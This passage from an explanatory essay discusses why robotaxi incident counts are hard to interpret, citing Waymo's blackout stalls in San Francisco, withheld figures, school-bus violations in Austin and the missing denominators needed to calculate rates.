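Incident reports also depend on who is watching. Investigators could reconstruct the Austin case because the school bus carried cameras that film passing vehicles. If an agent gives a wrong answer about a delivery van on an empty street, nobody is likely to report it. San Francisco identified only 42 separate incidents on the day of the blackout, compared with Waymo's 1,593 stops, because city staff were too busy to record more. The city had also counted six incidents on the Saturday before, an ordinary day, that would never have made the news.

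Companies have most of the missing numbers. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first refused to reveal how many cars had stalled in the blackout, calling the figure a trade secret. Waymo released the total three weeks later, but the city still cannot see how long each stop lasted or where it happened. Regulators can also omit figures. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA said most of the school-bus incidents came after Waymo's update but did not publish the total behind that statement.

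Even published counts may not be enough to calculate a rate. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo's cars had received at least two dozen violations for passing school buses in Austin by late January 2026, and that Waymo said they safely encountered thousands of school buses a week across the United States. Dividing the first figure by the second would be meaningless because the first covers only one city. Waymo also noted that human drivers in the Austin school district had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year, and said it was confident that its cars do better. That may be true, but there are far more human drivers, and the comparison requires the number of school buses each group encountered.

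A company could find out how often its agents are wrong by having experienced staff review a random sample of their answers, including those that caused no trouble. Waymo already assesses its agents on correctness, so it probably has an estimate.
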